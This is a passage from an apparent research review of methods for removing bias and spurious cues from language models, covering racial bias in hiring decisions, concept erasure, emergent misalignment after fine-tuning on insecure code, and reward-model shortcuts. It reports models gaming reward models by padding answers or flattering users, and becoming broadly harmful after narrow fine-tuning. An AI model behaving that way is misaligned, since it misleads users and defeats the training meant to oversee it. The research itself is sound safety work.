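| Setting | No edit | Race part averaged | Race part deleted |
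|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 (55%) | 5.8 (60%) | 2.6 (63%) |
| Hiring | 8.6 (64%) | 5.3 (67%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hiring, subspace from admissions | 7.3 (66%) | 2.7 (70%) | 12.2 (10%) |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 (41%) | 3.1 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 (54%) | 4.8 (74%) | 28.9 (52%) |

The last three rows show results for a subspace fitted to the original admissions prompts. Averaging also worked for hiring, but when the profile was reformatted as a list, the edited model rejected almost everyone. A model that rejects everyone has a perfect bias score, so the score means little without the acceptance rate. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire representation worked about as well as averaging only the race part. The method also reduced bias in Llama 3.2 3B for admissions but not for hiring.

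Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with four larger open models and real résumés. With a simple prompt, instructions not to discriminate kept racial gaps in interview rates to about two percentage points or less. Adding a description of the company Meta raised the gap to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. The same description produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Karvonen and Marks tested their remedy only on the open models because it requires access to internal activations.

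Their edit changes each activation v to

v − (v·u − b) u,

where u is a direction that separates the groups and b is the midpoint between the groups' average positions along it. Every applicant then has the same value along u. They applied this for race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than one point. The directions came from a separate synthetic dataset, yet the edit also worked when the model was given a description of General Motors and told to accept only the top 10% of applicants, and even when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a college's alumni network. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

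The edit's effect on the quality of hiring decisions is less clear. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group would add only six points to the average. The edit must also have changed the model's standards in some other way. Nobody had labelled which applicants deserved interviews, so we can't tell whether the new standards were better.

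Both hiring studies measured how decisions change with race and whether the remedy works in new contexts, but neither measured accuracy when the correlation between race and qualifications changes. Karvonen and Marks didn't test whether a new probe could still recover race from the edited activations, and their edit doesn't guarantee that a linear probe would fail. They rescale the difference between the groups' averages before using it as u, so removing u may not make those averages equal, whereas LEACE would.

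Résumés contain many other clues that could reveal an applicant's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore and found that languages helped the models infer ethnicity and hobbies helped them infer gender. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that influence hiring rates can differ between groups even when the decisions don't directly show it. So equal decisions in one test are weak evidence that a model has stopped encoding race or gender.

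*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) measured both encoding and behaviour in Llama-2-7B. It edited representations so that the model would favour words for the opposite gender, then trained new probes to recover the original gender and the profession.

| Edit | Words for the opposite gender favoured | Probe for original gender | Probe for profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
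| Matching the averages | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Adding a fixed direction | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| The paper's nonlinear method | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Adding a fixed direction reversed the model's behaviour in most cases but made the original gender almost perfectly recoverable. This can happen because the edit pushes the representations of men and women in opposite directions, which may leave the two groups on swapped sides and further apart than before. The nonlinear method hid gender better but lost some information about profession. The aim was to reverse gender rather than make the model ignore it, but the result shows that changing a language model's output does not necessarily remove the attribute from its representation.

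### Keeping an unwanted concept out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as confounding. The dataset's creators asked for code that looked as if a malicious person wrote it, so every example combines the task with a malicious persona. In an earlier experiment, fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material did not produce the misalignment.

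One existing remedy, concept ablation fine-tuning, deletes directions linked to the unwanted concept from the model's activations while it trains. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this removes too much, because the model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, tries to prevent only new reliance on it:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how each weight matrix changes.
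2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change, written uvᵀ. The persona should dominate this pattern because it is the same in every example, whereas the task varies.
3. Start again from the original model, and remove that pattern from every gradient g by using g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ instead.

No step needs labels for the persona. The guarantee assumes that the persona's effect on the gradients is much stronger than the task's and points in a consistent direction. If the task's effect is stronger, step 2 could select part of the task.

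The table shows three experiments. "Misaligned" is the share of harmful answers to general questions, after excluding incoherent ones.

| Method | Insecure code: misaligned | Insecure code: task score | Bad medical advice: misaligned | Medical task score (0–5) | Finance posts: right-leaning answers | Finance score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
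| Ablation during training | 0.5–2.4% | 84.8–87.3% | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | – | – | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

In the first two tasks, the model scores well by behaving badly within a narrow area, such as writing vulnerable code, so a good method keeps the task score high while preventing harmful answers elsewhere. GRASP did this best for code. For medical advice, ablation after training lowered misalignment slightly more than GRASP but badly hurt performance on the task. For finance, every form of fine-tuning gave worse results than the original model, which gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for the content of its advice.

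These experiments measure robustness, because the test questions separate the persona or slant from the task, but they don't measure debiasing. GRASP is designed to leave the concept in the representation, just as an encoder can still represent gender after the head stops using it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested how far such a remedy generalises. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of many features, to find 20 features that control misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them repaired a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalised any shift in these features from their values in the original model towards misalignment.

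Applying a strong penalty while fine-tuning the model to give bad financial advice reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the later layers reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. The features found with financial data also worked in six other areas, such as law and car repair. At one setting, misalignment in those areas fell by 93% on average, while incoherence rose by 2.7 points and task performance fell by about 4%.

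But with longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. A new search found other features in the same layer that could control misalignment, and penalising those too kept it lower. INLP and adversarial training have a similar weakness. Like GRASP, this study measured behaviour outside the training task, not whether a probe could still detect the concept.

### How length and flattery become cues for quality

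A reward model gives an answer a score r, and training fits the scores to human choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs because thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that only counted words would then predict 70% of the choices correctly. During reinforcement learning, a language model is trained to produce answers that score highly, and it can raise its score by adding words without being more thorough. A classifier's shortcut usually fails on new data, but here reinforcement learning itself produces the data on which the shortcut fails. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this process greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

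Flattery, or sycophancy, works the same way if people tend to choose answers that agree with them. The preference can also come from a model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices under written principles that discouraged sycophancy, and sycophancy still received a positive weight. Formatting cues are easier to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold text.

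Researchers test robustness with pairs of answers in which the cue favours the wrong one. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one such test from human choices in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and at least as heavily formatted. The hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark also includes pairs in which style favours the wrong answer.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) improved accuracy on this hard part by 14.2 points by reweighting the training pairs, without lowering accuracy on the whole benchmark. They calculated the weights for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, but the same weights also worked for the versions with 2 and 27 billion and partly for a Llama model. They compare this with a gain of 13.2 points for *SteerRM* (2026), which switches off formatting features inside the reward model when it scores an answer. Reweighting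 data and editing representations therefore improved robustness by similar amounts, but neither figure measures whether a probe could still detect the formatting.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) deletes probe directions from a reward model's last representation h, much as INLP does. With a linear head w and a direction p of length one, deleting p completely gives the score

w·(h − (p·h) p) = (w − (w·p) p)·h.

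The right-hand side leaves the representation unchanged and removes p from the head instead. Each answer gets the same score either way, so changing the head alone could have produced any gain in robustness from this edit.

### Penalising dependence on the cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues apply counterfactual invariance to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), treating the answer's length or another spurious factor as the attribute. They derive from an assumed causal graph that an invariant reward must be independent of the factor, but acknowledge that independence doesn't guarantee invariance. They group answers by the factor, such as by length range, and penalise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. A second version of the penalty compares the groups separately within chosen and rejected answers.

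Llama-3 8B was trained with each reward model, and the resulting language models were tested. The review figures are average accuracies on reviews that mention a concept, such as food or music, that was associated with positive reviews in training.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Overall penalty | Penalty within chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 answers included "Yes, you are right" | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
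| Yelp reviews | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Film reviews | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Shoe reviews | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

Neither version was consistently better. The within-label penalty did much better on sycophancy, as we might expect when the phrase and the label are correlated, but it lost 16 points on film reviews. The user's suggested answer was correct in the sycophancy prompts, so that test measured how often the model said "Yes, you are right", not whether it endorsed mistakes. The accuracies on reviews with the concept give some evidence about robustness, but none of the tests measured what a probe could recover from the representation.

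### A reward model with a guarantee

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, first try to separate the spurious causes of a text from the others, and then train the reward model only on the others. They assume that hidden variables Z generate each text T through a function that one could reverse,

T = g(Z), Z = (Z_C, Z_S).

An observed variable S, such as the answer's length, stands in for the spurious attribute. Z_S contains the hidden variables that depend on S, and Z_C those that are independent of it. The main assumption is that S affects Z_S strongly enough that any event involving Z_S has different probabilities for at least two values of S. The theorem is then that a model which reproduces the data distribution can recover Z_C up to an invertible transformation. The recovered representation contains everything in Z_C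 and nothing else, so a reward based on it is counterfactually invariant to S.

The guarantee depends on that independence. If better answers are longer in the training data, quality depends on S and counts as a spurious variable under the theorem. The same problem arises when a method removes gender from skewed biographies. It also affects the paper's own sycophancy experiment, where the phrase "Yes, you are right" appears in 80% of the correct answers to users with a correct opinion and in 20% of the wrong answers to users with an incorrect one. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. A representation fully independent of the phrase therefore can't determine exactly which answers are correct.

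A second theorem covers the case where nobody has measured S. It assumes several human raters whose rewards depend linearly on different sets of hidden variables, and shows that the variables shared by all of them can be recovered. This works only if every rater uses all of Z_C and no spurious variable influences every rater. If all the raters favour long answers, for example, length is treated as genuine. The experiments test only the case where S is known.

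The method, CARD, has two stages. An encoder based on BERT compresses each text into estimates of Z_C and Z_S, and a decoder based on GPT-2 reconstructs the text from both. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × (distance from the assumed distribution of Z given S) + λ × (dependence between the estimated Z_C and S).

The second stage trains a small network to score answers from the estimated Z_C alone.

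On artificial data, where the true Z_C is known, the researchers predicted the true variables from the estimates and vice versa. The average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.83. This is evidence that the separation works, although the average doesn't distinguish between losing part of Z_C and retaining part of Z_S.

For text, the researchers changed the correlation directly. In the sycophancy test, they varied the proportion that was 80% in training from 10% to 80% in the test data. In the concept test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the researchers weakened or reversed this link in the test data. The table shows each reward model's lowest accuracy across the test sets.

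| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on BERT representations | 47% | 31% |
| Invariance penalty of Wang and colleagues | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly more robust than the other methods, but its lowest accuracy was only 11 to 14 points above chance. In the sycophancy test, its accuracy stayed within 5 points of that of a model trained on data without the added phrase, which suggests that even that model reached at most about 68% accuracy on CARD's worst test set. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the models' small size rather than from bias. The weak result for the invariance penalty doesn't contradict the gains Wang and colleagues reported, because they used a much larger model and measured the text it generated.

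Ng and colleagues also trained reward models on the estimated Z_S alone and on both parts of the representation together. In the concept test, Z_S alone gave a lowest accuracy of 53%, and both parts together gave 55%, so leaving out Z_S improved robustness. On the text data, they did not probe the estimated Z_C for the phrase or the concept, so the experiments don't show how completely the method removed them.

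### Counterfactual answers and separate factors

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the reward model's training pairs. A language model rewrites an answer so that it differs mainly in one quality that should matter, and the better version becomes the preferred answer. Because these edits may also change length or style by accident, the method adds pairs in which both answers respond to an unrelated question, and labels them as ties. Bullet points, for example, then do not raise the score of an answer to the wrong question. Unlike CARD, the method needs no label for the spurious attribute, but it needs a list of the qualities that should matter. It trains the reward model not to use a cue in scoring, but does not require removing the cue from the representation.

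Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also split the representation into two parts and let the reward depend only on the part they call causal. An adversary predicts human preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information helps it. But if length predicts preferences in the training data, this pushes length out of the non-causal part, while the preference loss favours keeping it in the causal part. The split therefore has no guarantee like CARD's. They report better accuracy on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. These are tests of behaviour, and a new benchmark differs in many ways besides the correlation with length.

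*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) comes closer to removing the attribute from the representation itself. It makes the representation less predictive of whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. But it tests for length bias by measuring the correlation between an answer's length and its score, which is again a property of the model's output.

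Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models use several correlated cues, and that suppressing length is most likely to make them rely more on sycophancy and expressed confidence. Length can also carry real information. In an earlier study cited in the paper, two methods that weakened the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.
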